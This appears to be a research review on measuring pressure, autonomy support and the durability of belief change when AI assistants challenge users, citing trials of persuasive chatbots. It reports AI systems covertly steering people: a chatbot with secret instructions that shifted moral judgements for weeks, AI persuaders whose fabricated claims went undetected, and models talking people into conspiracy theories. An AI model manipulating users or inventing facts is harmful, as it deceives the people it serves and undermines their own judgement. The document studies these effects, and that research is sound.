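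Gardner and colleagues published the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale in 1993 to measure how coerced patients felt on entering a mental hospital. Patients judge five statements, including that coming in was their own idea and that they had more influence than anyone else over whether they came. A reworded influence statement would be useful after the assistant flags an inconsistency, because it comes close to measuring whether the user feels independent of another's will. The statement about whose idea it was would not help, because the assistant raises the conflict in both the plain and the safeguarded version. Patients also rate a definite event, their admission, while a user who leaves the conflict unresolved has no equivalent event to rate. Few people are likely to feel that a chatbot coerced them, so most scores would probably be at the bottom of the scale.

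### An experiment on chatbot feedback

Cox and colleagues tried the reactance items in a situation fairly similar to an AI pointing out a user's inconsistency. Their 158 American participants imagined that they had resolved to do one thing but now intended to do another. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure had decided to eat better but was about to order fries and a Coke. When participants typed in the new intention, a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, tried to correct it.

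The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The direct one told participants what they should and should not do. The polite one made suggestions, such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal." The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage, meaning it let a criticism slip and then softened it. Each participant went through one scenario about personal life and one about society, such as flying or voting. The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 7, and the last column gives the share of conversations after which participants wrote that they would change their decision.

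| Chatbot | Threat to freedom | Anger | Guilt | Persuasiveness | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 2.10 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 3.00 | 22% |

The polite chatbot seemed less threatening than the direct one (d = 0.77) or the one with verbal leakage (d = 0.90). The threat items can therefore detect differences in how an assistant words a single message, which is encouraging for a study of safeguards.

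The results also suggest that people can tell pressure from discomfort if researchers ask about them separately. The direct chatbot seemed more threatening than the polite one but did not make people feel significantly guiltier. Participants felt guiltier in the personal scenarios than in the societal ones, but perceived threat did not differ significantly between the two.

The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about flags. Participants were playing a role, so the broken resolution wasn't their own. The researchers told the direct chatbot that it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two were free to give some, so the direct chatbot may have seemed threatening partly because it didn't explain itself. Every average threat score was below 3 out of 7, so a safeguard could lower the score of an already mild flag only slightly.

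### Counting demands to decide

Ratings depend on what users notice and are willing to report. The documentation for the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* reports a modest correlation, often around 0.4, between self-reported effort or interest and actual behaviour. Researchers can also use the transcript to count how often the assistant asked the user to decide. This measure comes from the audit of the reflection agent, whose trial was about careers.

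Soh and colleagues (2026) ran that trial twice, with young adults who spent four days on career activities. Participants chose a goal, picked an obstacle and a way around it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to do this either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or through a written survey with nearly identical questions. Everyone also filled in surveys before and after the activities and again a month later. The first study had 165 college students. For the second, the researchers recruited 277 people online to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, and 224 of them finished.

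In the second study, people who talked to the agent ended up less settled than those who wrote alone. They explored their commitments in less depth (β = −0.08), identified with them less (−0.07), made weaker career commitments (−0.07) and had more career doubt (0.04). They also reported less sense of purpose and meaning (−0.08). But they were more flexible about careers (0.06), and a month later they were exploring a wider range of them (0.13). β is a standardised coefficient, which expresses a relationship in standard deviations. The agent probably caused these differences, but they are small. The difference in doubt is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

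In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal and colleagues audited the conversations from both studies to find out what might explain the results. Two people coded a sample of 200 turns. The researchers checked language models against the human coders, then used the models to label all 17,930 turns, which came from 185 people and 687 sessions. One code, the demand to decide, marked turns in which the agent asked the participant to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. The two human coders agreed well on it (κ = 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

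The agent in the second study made about ten demands per participant. Participants answered 1,145 of them, and 15.3% of those answers were not decisions, such as combining the options or saying "I don't know". The agent almost always asked again. Asking again produced a commitment 55% of the time, but people worded these commitments less firmly than any others, with an average certainty of 3.82 out of 5 compared with about 4.3. One exchange in nine ended with the participant describing obstacles or frustration. The written survey asked for each decision once and accepted any answer.

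Among the 107 people with complete data, the more often the agent asked someone to decide, the more doubtful that person was at the end (β = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36), after adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender. The association also held after adjusting for how much people wrote and how long they spent. Of the 32 associations that the researchers tested between behaviour in the conversations and final outcomes, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Praise was not associated with any outcome, although the agent praised some people in 24% of its turns and others in 73%.

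This evidence is observational. Hesitant people drew more demands, and adjusting for initial doubt only partly corrects for this, since someone can start out confident and become unsure halfway through. The association also shrank to 0.13 when the researchers left out the planning activity. In the first study, which had only 51 people, it was 0.10 and not significant. Repeated demands, which come closest to nagging, were not significantly associated with doubt on their own (0.12), and no behaviour in the conversations predicted anything at the one-month follow-up.

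The trial's small effects are a further reason to doubt that demands do much harm. If demands added a lot of doubt, people who received about ten each should have ended clearly more doubtful than people who wrote alone. They didn't, but the survey's own questions may also have raised doubt, or something else about the agent may have lowered it.

Doubt isn't a measure of pressure either. It was a bad sign in a programme meant to help people commit to a career, but a user who finds that her view about chicken is less well supported than she thought may feel more doubt because the conversation went well.

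Even without the link to doubt, the count is useful as a direct measure of pressure to answer. In a study of flags, coders would count the turns in which the AI asks the user to resolve the conflict, and count separately those that come after she has declined or given a mixed answer. "Would you like to look at them?" only asks for permission, so it is not a demand. "How do you square them?" is harder to classify, because it invites her to explain herself but also presumes that she can. Coders should decide how to classify it before they see any transcripts, because it appears in the plain flag but not in the safeguarded one.

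Coders could also mark demands that favour one option. In the career trial, 45% of demands came with praise or approval in the same turn. A comparable case would be the assistant telling the user that giving up chicken sounds admirable, then asking what she will do. Marking these demands separately would help distinguish pressure to choose a particular option from pressure to give any answer at all.

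Counting demands can show whether an assistant actually accepted refusals, which matters because agents sometimes ignore their instructions. The count cannot show by itself that a safeguard works, because an assistant that accepts refusals makes fewer repeated demands by definition. Counting can also show whether users who received more demands felt more pressure, but researchers would need to randomise the demands to find out whether they cause pressure. When a user writes, "I'd rather not decide," a computer could choose at random between dropping the subject and asking once more.

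### Steering that users don't feel, and challenges that they do

Cox and colleagues instructed all three chatbots to move the user toward a target behaviour. Users rated the polite one least threatening, and it changed the most decisions. If felt pressure were the only measure, the chatbot that moved people most would look like the one that best protected their autonomy. It may have done no harm and changed people's minds by giving them reasons, but the ratings would look the same if it had been better at steering them.

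Some safeguards raise the same problem. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people received direct requests, polite requests, or direct requests followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse. The reminder made requests seem less threatening, and people complied more. "You don't have to decide now, or at all" is a similar reminder. It may make a user freer to leave the conflict unresolved, or it may only make her feel freer while she goes along with the assistant.

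Felt pressure can also be high when the assistant has done nothing wrong. Suppose a user says she buys cheap chicken because it is the only protein she can afford, and the assistant replies that lentils cost less. The reply is relevant and, if it is true, removes one of her justifications for buying the chicken. She might well agree that the message tried to pressure her. One participant who got the direct chatbot wanted to watch TV "just to spite the algorithm," while admitting that the advice was correct. If researchers counted every increase in felt pressure as a harm, an assistant would score best by never bringing up anything awkward.

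Even so, measuring felt pressure is a good way to detect an assistant that makes it noticeably hard to disagree or decline, most clearly by nagging. If autonomy means experienced volition, feeling pushed is itself a loss of autonomy. A high score gives researchers a reason to look at what happened, although a low score does not rule out other failures, such as hidden steering.

Comparing safeguarded flags with plain ones also makes a high pressure score easier to interpret. Both groups face the same conflict, which should warrant about the same discomfort in each. If users report more pressure after plain flags, the difference is more likely to come from how the assistant handled the conflict. This reasoning fails if many users refuse permission and never see the conflict, because their ratings would be low only because they never discussed it. Researchers should report how many users refused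 and keep them in the comparison.

The transcripts can help explain the remaining differences. If users in one group report more pressure and the assistant repeatedly asked them to decide, nagging is the most likely reason. If it asked only once, evaluators should check whether it used loaded wording or made a good argument that users found hard to answer.

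## Autonomy-support questionnaires

An assistant can avoid pressuring a user without helping her make up her own mind. Self-determination theorists call that help autonomy support, which means acknowledging a person's perspective and leaving her a choice. Researchers usually measure it by asking the person it was meant to help. Her answers can show whether she found the assistant respectful, but a large trial of AI interviewers suggests that they reveal little about whether the assistant steered her.

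### Volition rather than independence

Self-determination theory treats autonomy as the experience of acting willingly, so people don't have to act alone to be autonomous. A user who asks the assistant about eating chicken, finds its answer convincing and gladly follows it has acted autonomously, even though she might never have reached that conclusion without it. Another user consults nobody and gives up chicken only because she would hate herself otherwise. She has acted independently but not very autonomously, because she acted out of guilt.

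If autonomy is an experience, people can report it on a questionnaire. Some questionnaires ask people how willingly they acted, and others ask how well someone else supported their autonomy.

Geoffrey Williams and colleagues, including Deci and Ryan, introduced the Health Care Climate Questionnaire in a 1996 study of a weight-loss programme. Patients rate their doctor or care team from 1 to 7 on 15 statements, or on six in a short version. One statement is "I feel that my physician has provided me choices and options." Others concern whether the doctor listens, cares about the patient and handles people's emotions well.

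The perceived-choice subscale of the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory has seven statements about a person's own reasons for doing an activity, such as "I did this activity because I wanted to." When the assistant has flagged an inconsistency, it isn't obvious which activity "this activity" refers to. A user may have wanted to chat with the assistant but felt she had no choice about discussing chicken.

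The Client Evaluation of Counseling Scale has 12 items, most of them about the counsellor. Clients rate, from "not at all" to "always", how often the counsellor did things such as telling them what to do or acting as a partner in change. A few items are about the client, including whether she felt pressured or hopeful. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) used this scale to compare AI interviewers.

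Researchers have also adapted these ideas to technology. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people rate an interface for planning a robot's kitchen tasks on the five-item Perceived Autonomy Scale. The scale's items are about the system, for example "The system let me do things my own way."

Questionnaires can have users rate the assistant or their own sense of choice, and the two ratings can differ. Suppose the assistant names all four resolutions and tells the user that she needn't decide, but she still feels morally obliged to resolve the inconsistency. She could accurately rate the assistant highly and her own sense of choice poorly. Ratings of the assistant are a better measure of whether users noticed the safeguards, while ratings of their own experience are closer to what the theory means by autonomy.

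### Reliability and validation

A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently people answer a set of items that should all measure the same thing. If people's answers vary about equally on each item, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

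Alpha is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they correlate perfectly. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum.

Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, found an alpha of only 0.58 for three perceived-choice items adapted from the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory. Their 300 participants wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens, and each received an app for that goal. The same participants' answers to three value and usefulness items from the inventory had an alpha of 0.92. These alphas imply an average correlation of about 0.32 between the perceived-choice items and 0.79 between the value items.

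Having only three items may be part of the problem. With the same average correlation between items, a seven-item version would have an alpha of 0.76. The researchers also reworded the items so that "this activity" meant creating, reviewing and selecting the app. Participants picked a goal and some features, but three of the five groups could not revise the app they got, so someone might have felt free in one part of the activity but not another. Omega, a reliability estimate that allows some items to be better indicators than others, was higher, at 0.73.

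Low reliability makes real effects harder to detect. Random error spreads out scores, which shrinks the standardised effect in proportion to the square root of the reliability. If safeguards would raise users' sense of choice by 0.25 standard deviations on a perfectly reliable scale, the measured effect would be only 0.19 on a scale with a reliability of 0.58. To have an 80% chance of detecting this smaller effect, a study would need about 430 people per group instead of 250.

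However, a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures autonomy, because five rewordings of "The assistant was nice to me" would also have a high alpha.

Ahmed and colleagues' results give some reason to think that when people answer perceived-choice items, they are partly rating how well a product suits them. In four of their groups, a language model built the app. The researchers varied whether the model received the participant's answers about their interests and whether the participant could ask for revisions. Compared with people who had neither, people whose app drew on their interests reported more choice (d = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.70), although they had no more options. People who could ask for revisions did have more options, but they reported no detectable increase in choice. The effect of personalisation may be due to chance, because it came from an exploratory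 analysis and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Schroder and colleagues used the Perceived Autonomy Scale in a study where 35 participants each tried three versions of a robot interface. Participants rated their autonomy higher when they could inspect and edit the robot's plan than when the interface hid it (3.50 against 3.15 out of 5), so the scale detected a real difference in control. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. But people who gave higher autonomy ratings also tended to give higher usability ratings (r = 0.635), and correcting for the unreliability of both scales raises that correlation to about 0.72. Some of the correlation is legitimate, since having control can make a tool easier to use, but it could also mean that an assistant would score higher on autonomy just by being more pleasant to use.

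Scales borrowed from clinics need to be validated again because their items can mean something different when the helper is an AI. A patient who rates her doctor on "choices and options" is thinking of treatments. A user may feel that the assistant gave her a choice when it mentioned two ways to resolve an inconsistency, without realising that there were two more. She may also not know how to answer an item about whether the assistant cares about her.

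Researchers could begin by asking a few users to explain their answers aloud. They could then run a small experiment that independently varies whether the assistant is warm or curt and whether it leaves all four resolutions open or only one. If the scale measures autonomy support rather than manners, its scores should depend mainly on how many resolutions the assistant leaves open, not on its warmth.

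### Motivational interviewing by AI

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor asks open questions and reflects back what the client says, so that the client supplies her own reasons for changing a habit. Counsellors call her arguments for changing "change talk" and her arguments for staying the same "sustain talk". They explored both in early versions of the method, but current textbooks advise them to draw out change talk and avoid amplifying sustain talk, partly because clients who produce relatively more change talk are more likely to change.

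The evidence for leaving out the other side is mixed. Chopra and colleagues describe a 2006 trial by Carey and colleagues in which a brief interview reduced students' drinking problems, but a version that also covered the pros and cons did not. But in 2015, Foster and colleagues found that an exercise weighing the pros and cons reduced drinking.

Chopra and colleagues compared these approaches in a trial with 2,719 social media users from the United States and Britain. In December 2025, they randomly assigned each user to one of four conversations, which lasted about 14 minutes on average. The interviewer ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

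- **Change Talk.** The interviewer asked what was bad about social media and how the user's habits conflicted with their values. It asked how important cutting back was from 0 to 10, then why the user had not given a lower number. It had instructions to redirect sustain talk and to slant its summaries toward what the user had said in favour of change.
- **Decisional Balance.** The interviewer asked about the good and the bad, and why the user's number was not lower and why it was not higher. Its summaries gave both sides equal weight.
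- **Direct Persuasion.** The interviewer opened with research on the harms of social media and took the position that the user should cut back. It argued, respectfully, with users who defended their habits, and pushed them to commit to a specific rule.
- **Control.** The interviewer asked about the user's daily routine and did not bring up social media.

Change Talk is close to a flag because the assistant asks users to find a conflict between their values and their habits. In the chicken example, the assistant might ask the user to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is to her to stop buying factory-farmed chicken. If she says 6, it asks why she didn't say 0, and she lists her reasons for stopping. An assistant using Decisional Balance would also ask why she didn't say 10, and she might bring up her budget.

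#### How users rated the interviewers

Chopra and colleagues plotted the ratings for each item and did not report an overall autonomy score. Users in the Direct Persuasion group were much more likely than those in the other groups to say that the interviewer argued for change, told them what to do, acted as an authority, pressured them and made them discuss unwanted topics. Change Talk raised ratings of pressure and of being told what to do only slightly above those for the control conversation, and Chopra and colleagues call Change Talk "predominantly autonomy-supportive."

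Users rated Decisional Balance and Change Talk similarly, but they rated Decisional Balance higher for discussing pros and cons, and lower for making them feel hopeful, confident and aware of a need to change.

Ratings on the items describing good counselling differed little between the persuader and the others. Users rated the persuader about as highly as the Change Talk interviewer for acting as a partner in change, even though they said that it pressured them. A study of safeguards should therefore report the items about pressure and authority separately, because in a total of all 12 items, a persuader's good ratings for helpfulness could offset its poor ratings for pressure and authority.

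#### How far the conversations moved users

Right after the conversation, users rated their motivation to cut back and answered questions about the costs and benefits of social media. They also chose between amounts of money and a year's access to an app that limits screen time. The researchers carried out the choices of 100 randomly selected users, which gave everyone a reason to choose honestly. More than two weeks later, 2,130 users took a follow-up survey.

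The table gives each conversation's effect relative to the control. SD means standard deviations, and n.s. means not significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Change Talk | Decisional Balance | Direct Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to cut back (SD) | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Perceived costs of social media (SD) | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| View that social media makes one's life worse (SD) | 0.27 | −0.16 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
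| Willingness to pay for the app | $0.82 | $0.15 (n.s.) | $0.35 (n.s.) |
| Motivation at follow-up (SD) | 0.15 | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.16 |
| Perceived costs at follow-up (SD) | 0.17 | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.12 |
| Daily use at follow-up (minutes) | −11.2 (n.s.) | −11.9 | −23.8 |

For comparison, people in the control group were willing to pay $3.00 for the app on average and reported using social media for 188 minutes a day at follow-up. The usage figures are self-reported. Only 444 people uploaded usable screenshots of their phone's usage records, which correlated at 0.53 with their self-reports. The two measures covered different sets of apps, so we wouldn't expect them to match perfectly.

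Users gave similar ratings to a slanted interviewer and a balanced one, but the slanted one increased their motivation more than twice as much. Compared with the control group, users were more inclined to say that social media made their lives worse after Change Talk, and less inclined after Decisional Balance. At follow-up, neither group differed significantly from the control group on this question, but they still differed from each other (p = 0.007).

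Change Talk also reduced the daily time users considered ideal by 7.8 minutes. Decisional Balance increased it by a nonsignificant 4.1 minutes, and the difference between the two was significant. The assistant's questions therefore affected users' goals as well as their motivation to pursue them.

This doesn't mean that Change Talk manipulated people. Before the trial, 82% of participants already used social media more than they considered ideal, and one-sidedness is easier to justify when an interviewer is helping people do what they want. Decisional Balance was not neutral either. It may have made users think more about the benefits of social media than they otherwise would have, and it ended by asking them to plan how to cut back. But if autonomy requires independence from another's will, it matters that the interviewer's instructions influenced users' conclusions, and the ratings barely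 reflected that influence.

Direct Persuasion received the worst ratings for pressure, but it helped people most in doing what they had said they wanted. Before the conversations, each user had named an ideal amount of daily use. At follow-up, 10.9% of the control group reported use within ten minutes of their ideal. Direct Persuasion raised that share by 7.0 percentage points, while Change Talk and Decisional Balance raised it by a nonsignificant 2.9 and 0.9 points. Someone who judges autonomy by whether people act on the desires they endorse could therefore prefer Direct Persuasion despite its ratings. However, its advantage may have come from the specific rules it got people to adopt, not from the pressure.

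### Could a manipulative assistant score well?

Many behaviours that earn high ratings for autonomy support can also be used to manipulate people. A skilled manipulator listens, remembers what the other person said, seems to care and lets her feel that the idea was hers. Most of this would raise scores on the Health Care Climate Questionnaire, which includes items on trust, acceptance and emotional skill. An assistant designed to make a user stop buying chicken might get full marks from her by asking permission, sympathising about her budget and offering four options, even if it described three of them so poorly that she was bound to pick the fourth.

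An expert who rates the transcript may not catch this either. Chopra and colleagues used a language model to score the motivational interviews with a standard coding manual. On 14 training transcripts, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of human experts. Change Talk and Decisional Balance received nearly the same average scores out of 5 for partnership (3.97 and 4.01) and empathy (4.03 and 4.06). The manual's other two overall scores are for cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk, so an interviewer scores better for steering the conversation toward change, whether or not the client goes along. That makes sense in addiction treatment, but it is the wrong standard for a conversation that should leave the user free to keep buying chicken.

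Counts from the transcripts were more informative. Users mentioned about three benefits of social media in the average Change Talk conversation, and about 50% more in Decisional Balance. A study of flagged inconsistencies could count how many reasons the user gives for each resolution and how many of them the assistant includes in its summary. User ratings can also help, since users rated Decisional Balance highest for discussing pros and cons. An item such as "The assistant took my reasons for keeping both views seriously" might detect slant that an item about feeling pressured would miss.

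Some philosophers worry that good ratings could be a symptom of lost autonomy. *Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems*, a philosophy dissertation, argues that users of automated coaches may become complacent about checking the coach's suggestions against their own goals, plans and values. Complacent users determine less of their own lives but would have few complaints to record on a questionnaire.

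Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that a user's sense of acting freely matters in itself. A user who feels bossed around has had a worse conversation, whatever she concludes. If a scale measures that feeling well, it would be unfair to fault it for failing to detect hidden instructions, which it wasn't designed to detect.

Autonomy-support ratings also predict outcomes in health research. In the weight-loss study that introduced the Health Care Climate Questionnaire, patients who rated the staff as more supportive had more autonomous reasons for taking part, and those with more autonomous reasons lost more weight and kept more of it off. These are correlations, and patients may rate the staff more favourably because they are doing well. Chopra and colleagues randomised the style of conversation and found that the interviewer rated most pressuring had as large an effect on motivation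 at follow-up as Change Talk did. But the follow-up was at two weeks, and self-determination theorists would expect the benefits of willing change to appear over months.

Even a strong link between ratings and health would not show whether the scales suit a study of flags. Researchers studying a weight-loss programme want participants to lose weight, so they can check whether those who give higher ratings lose more. The chicken conflict has no such target outcome. A user who decides that cheap protein isn't a minor pleasure could be just as autonomous as one who gives up chicken, so researchers cannot validate the scale by checking which way users resolve the conflict.

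A better check would be to give some users a deliberately slanted assistant. It would be as warm as the safeguarded assistant and offer the same permission to decline, but it would be instructed to dwell on every reason against buying chicken and skip all other reasons. If users rate the two assistants equally, the questionnaire may still be a good measure of how free they felt, but a good score would not be evidence that an assistant had left the conclusion to them.

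## How long the change of belief lasts

Ratings of pressure and autonomy support describe how a conversation felt at the time. Researchers can also wait a few weeks and ask the user again what she thinks about buying factory-farmed chicken. If she still holds the view she reached in the conversation, it is tempting to conclude that the view is really hers. The argument goes like this:

1. People tend to keep views that they adopted for reasons.
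2. People tend to drop views that they adopted under momentary pressure, once the pressure is gone.
3. So if a user's new view lasts, she probably adopted it for reasons, and therefore autonomously.

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a theory from psychology, supports the first two steps. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, draws on this model, according to which people who think hard about a message form lasting attitudes, while people who respond to superficial cues, such as an attractive speaker, change their minds quickly but not for long. There is also some evidence that the effect of social pressure wears off. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) reported that people's conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than three days.

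Even if changes of belief made for reasons tend to last and those made under pressure tend to fade, persistence may be weak evidence that a user changed their mind for reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the users who changed their minds did so for reasons and half did so under pressure. A month later, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second still hold their new view. Among the users whose new view lasted, 60% adopted it for reasons. We would have guessed 50% without the follow-up, so we learned little by waiting a month.

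The third step also does not detect influences that are neither good reasons nor momentary pressure. If the assistant tells the user something false about her supermarket's chickens, her new view could last until she learns the truth, and she may never learn it. Christman's revolutionary stayed devoted to her cause as long as she did not remember the torture that had produced her devotion.

### The retention ratio

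To say how much of a change survives, researchers can divide the treatment effect at follow-up by the treatment effect straight after the conversation:

retention ratio = effect at follow-up / effect straight after the conversation

Each effect is the difference from a control group at the same time. A ratio of 1 means the whole average effect lasted, and a ratio of 0 means none of it did.

For flags, it makes sense to count everyone who changed position, because users can resolve a conflict in different ways and opposite changes could cancel out in an average. Suppose 30% of users have changed position straight after a flag, compared with 10% of users who got no flag. A month later, the figures are 24% and 14%. The effect has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10, so the retention ratio is 0.5.

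The trial of AI interviewers who talked to people about cutting back on social media lets us compare ratios for more and less directive conversations. Chopra and colleagues surveyed users again after more than two weeks, and their effects imply these retention ratios:

| Conversation | Motivation to cut back | Perceived costs of social media |
|---|---|---|
| Change Talk | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Decisional Balance | 0.33 | 0.38 |
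| Direct Persuasion | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Direct Persuasion has the highest ratios, even though users rated it by far the most pressuring. If pressure made a change fade faster, its ratios should be the lowest. But the ranking is weak evidence, because the effects of Decisional Balance at follow-up were not statistically significant, and with about 530 users per group, a rough calculation puts its ratio for motivation anywhere from 0 to about 0.8. The trial gives no sign that less directive methods produce more durable change, though it also can't show that the change is less durable.

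A low ratio can also result from an inflated first measurement. Change Talk users had just spent about 14 minutes on their own reasons for cutting back, so some of the motivation they reported may have been a passing mood. Change Talk's effect at follow-up was nearly the same as Direct Persuasion's, so its ratio is lower only because its initial effect was larger. Researchers should report the effect at follow-up alongside the ratio.

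The ratio also describes only the group as a whole. A ratio of 0.3 could mean that everyone kept 30% of their change, or that 30% of people kept all of it and the others went back to their old view.

### Do reasons make a view last?

The best-known evidence that these changes last comes from work on conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4, which tailored its arguments to each person. People believed the theory less afterward, and the effect was still there two months later. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later study in which such changes did not depend on whether people thought the AI was a machine or a person, which is consistent with people responding to the arguments rather than to who made them. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*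 (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work by Costello and others in which language models talked people into conspiracy theories, so people may respond to arguments without being able to tell good ones from bad ones.

Sheen compared several kinds of argument over a longer period. In the first of two studies, 632 Americans rated their attitude to a legal market in kidneys on a scale from 1 to 9. Sheen randomly assigned them either to write a paragraph explaining their stance or to spend about four minutes with a chatbot that argued for legalisation. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model. Depending on the group, it appealed to the overall good, to moral principles such as personal liberty, or to emotion, or it told a story. The table shows how far each group's attitude moved from its starting point, in standardised units. The first figure for stories comes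 from Sheen's test statistic.

| Argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall good | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Moral principles | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Story | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Sheen points out that only stories still had a significant effect after seven weeks. But stories had a barely larger effect (0.22) than arguments from the overall good (0.19), and by 18 weeks the two were level. The more rational arguments did not clearly outlast the more intuitive ones. This is only a rough test, though, because a story can contain a reason. One of the chatbot's stories was about a woman with kidney failure who couldn't legally buy a kidney from a willing seller, and someone could sensibly count that in favour of a kidney market.

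The standardised difference between the chatbot groups and the control group was 0.42 straight after the conversation and 0.26 a week later, a retention ratio of 0.62. The differences after 7 and 18 weeks were 0.14 and 0.13, and neither was significant. The retention ratio at 18 weeks is about 0.3 in standardised units but about two thirds in points on the rating scale. The two ratios differ partly because people's changes were more spread out by then, and a standardised effect is divided by that spread. A study of flags should divide by the same standard deviation at both times.

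In the second study, 867 people either discussed kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or, in the control group, wrote about one of these policies. The chatbot told people why their own party supported the policy or why the other party opposed it. The difference from the control group fell from 0.36 to a nonsignificant 0.13 after one week, which gives a retention ratio of 0.36 (0.13/0.36). This is lower than the 0.62 in the first study, as we would expect if people gave less thought to arguments that came with a party label. But both ratios are imprecise, and the studies also used different models and topics. Sheen concludes that the change in the second study lasted, because the chatbot groups were still above their starting point a week later. But the control group had also risen slightly, which is why a retention ratio needs a control group at follow-up.

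A week after the conversation, Sheen also asked people in the second study to write down an argument from it. People who remembered an argument accurately had not changed their attitude more than people who didn't (r = −0.01). People who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more (r = 0.12). So people can keep a new view without remembering the argument for it. That isn't necessarily irrational, since nobody can remember every argument that convinced them. But if a user still avoids chicken and has forgotten why she gave it up, she can no longer check whether her reason was good, and her avoiding chicken doesn't show that the reason was good.

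According to Sheen, the chatbots persuaded people mostly by arguing that the policy was consistent with a worldview. If so, they were doing something close to pointing out an inconsistency. The sample replies from the first study don't fit this description very well, because they are mostly about saving lives and preventing exploitation.

### Do views fade if people had little chance to question them?

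Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models and people, including champion debaters, try to persuade participants on British policy issues by text chat. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers reasoned that long, rapid replies may give people less opportunity to question what they read. If so, the AI's effect should fade faster than the debaters', because under the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes changed with less scrutiny are less durable.

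In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. On a 100-point scale, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. That left 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans'. The humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so we can't be confident that the AI's effect lasted better, but there was no sign that it faded faster.

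Some of the attitudes that lasted in the experiments may rest on false claims. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's attitudes more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner had made things up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, followed people for a shorter time and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. These figures are hard to compare with 14% after about ten months, so researchers comparing safeguarded and plain flags should follow up both groups after the same delay.

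Older work by Rokeach also gives reason to doubt that the effects of pressure always wear off. In classroom sessions, the experimenter suggested that ranking equality low was selfish, yet the effect on students' rankings was larger after about sixteen months than after three weeks.

### Lasting change from hidden instructions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng and colleagues, provides the most direct counterexample to the argument from persistence. The final sample was 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

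In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four conversations, a control chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

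When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. The strictness analysis included only 26 participants, because many people had not rated any act below 5. Ratings in the control conversations did not change significantly.

Neither average changed significantly between the second and third ratings, although Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. Ratings in the control conversations also drifted down slightly. If we subtract that drift, the chatbot's effect on leniency was 0.47 points at both ratings, so the retention ratio was 1.0.

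Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That may be right, but someone could like two chatbots equally and still notice that one was arguing for something.

The sample was small and young, so the exact ratio means little. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway, but the paper reports analyses that rule this out as the explanation. The control chatbot never discussed the act, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the hidden instructions and how much from talking about the act for five minutes. After two weeks, the chatbot's overall effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved had disappeared, so a researcher who asked only about punishment might have concluded that no change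 had lasted.

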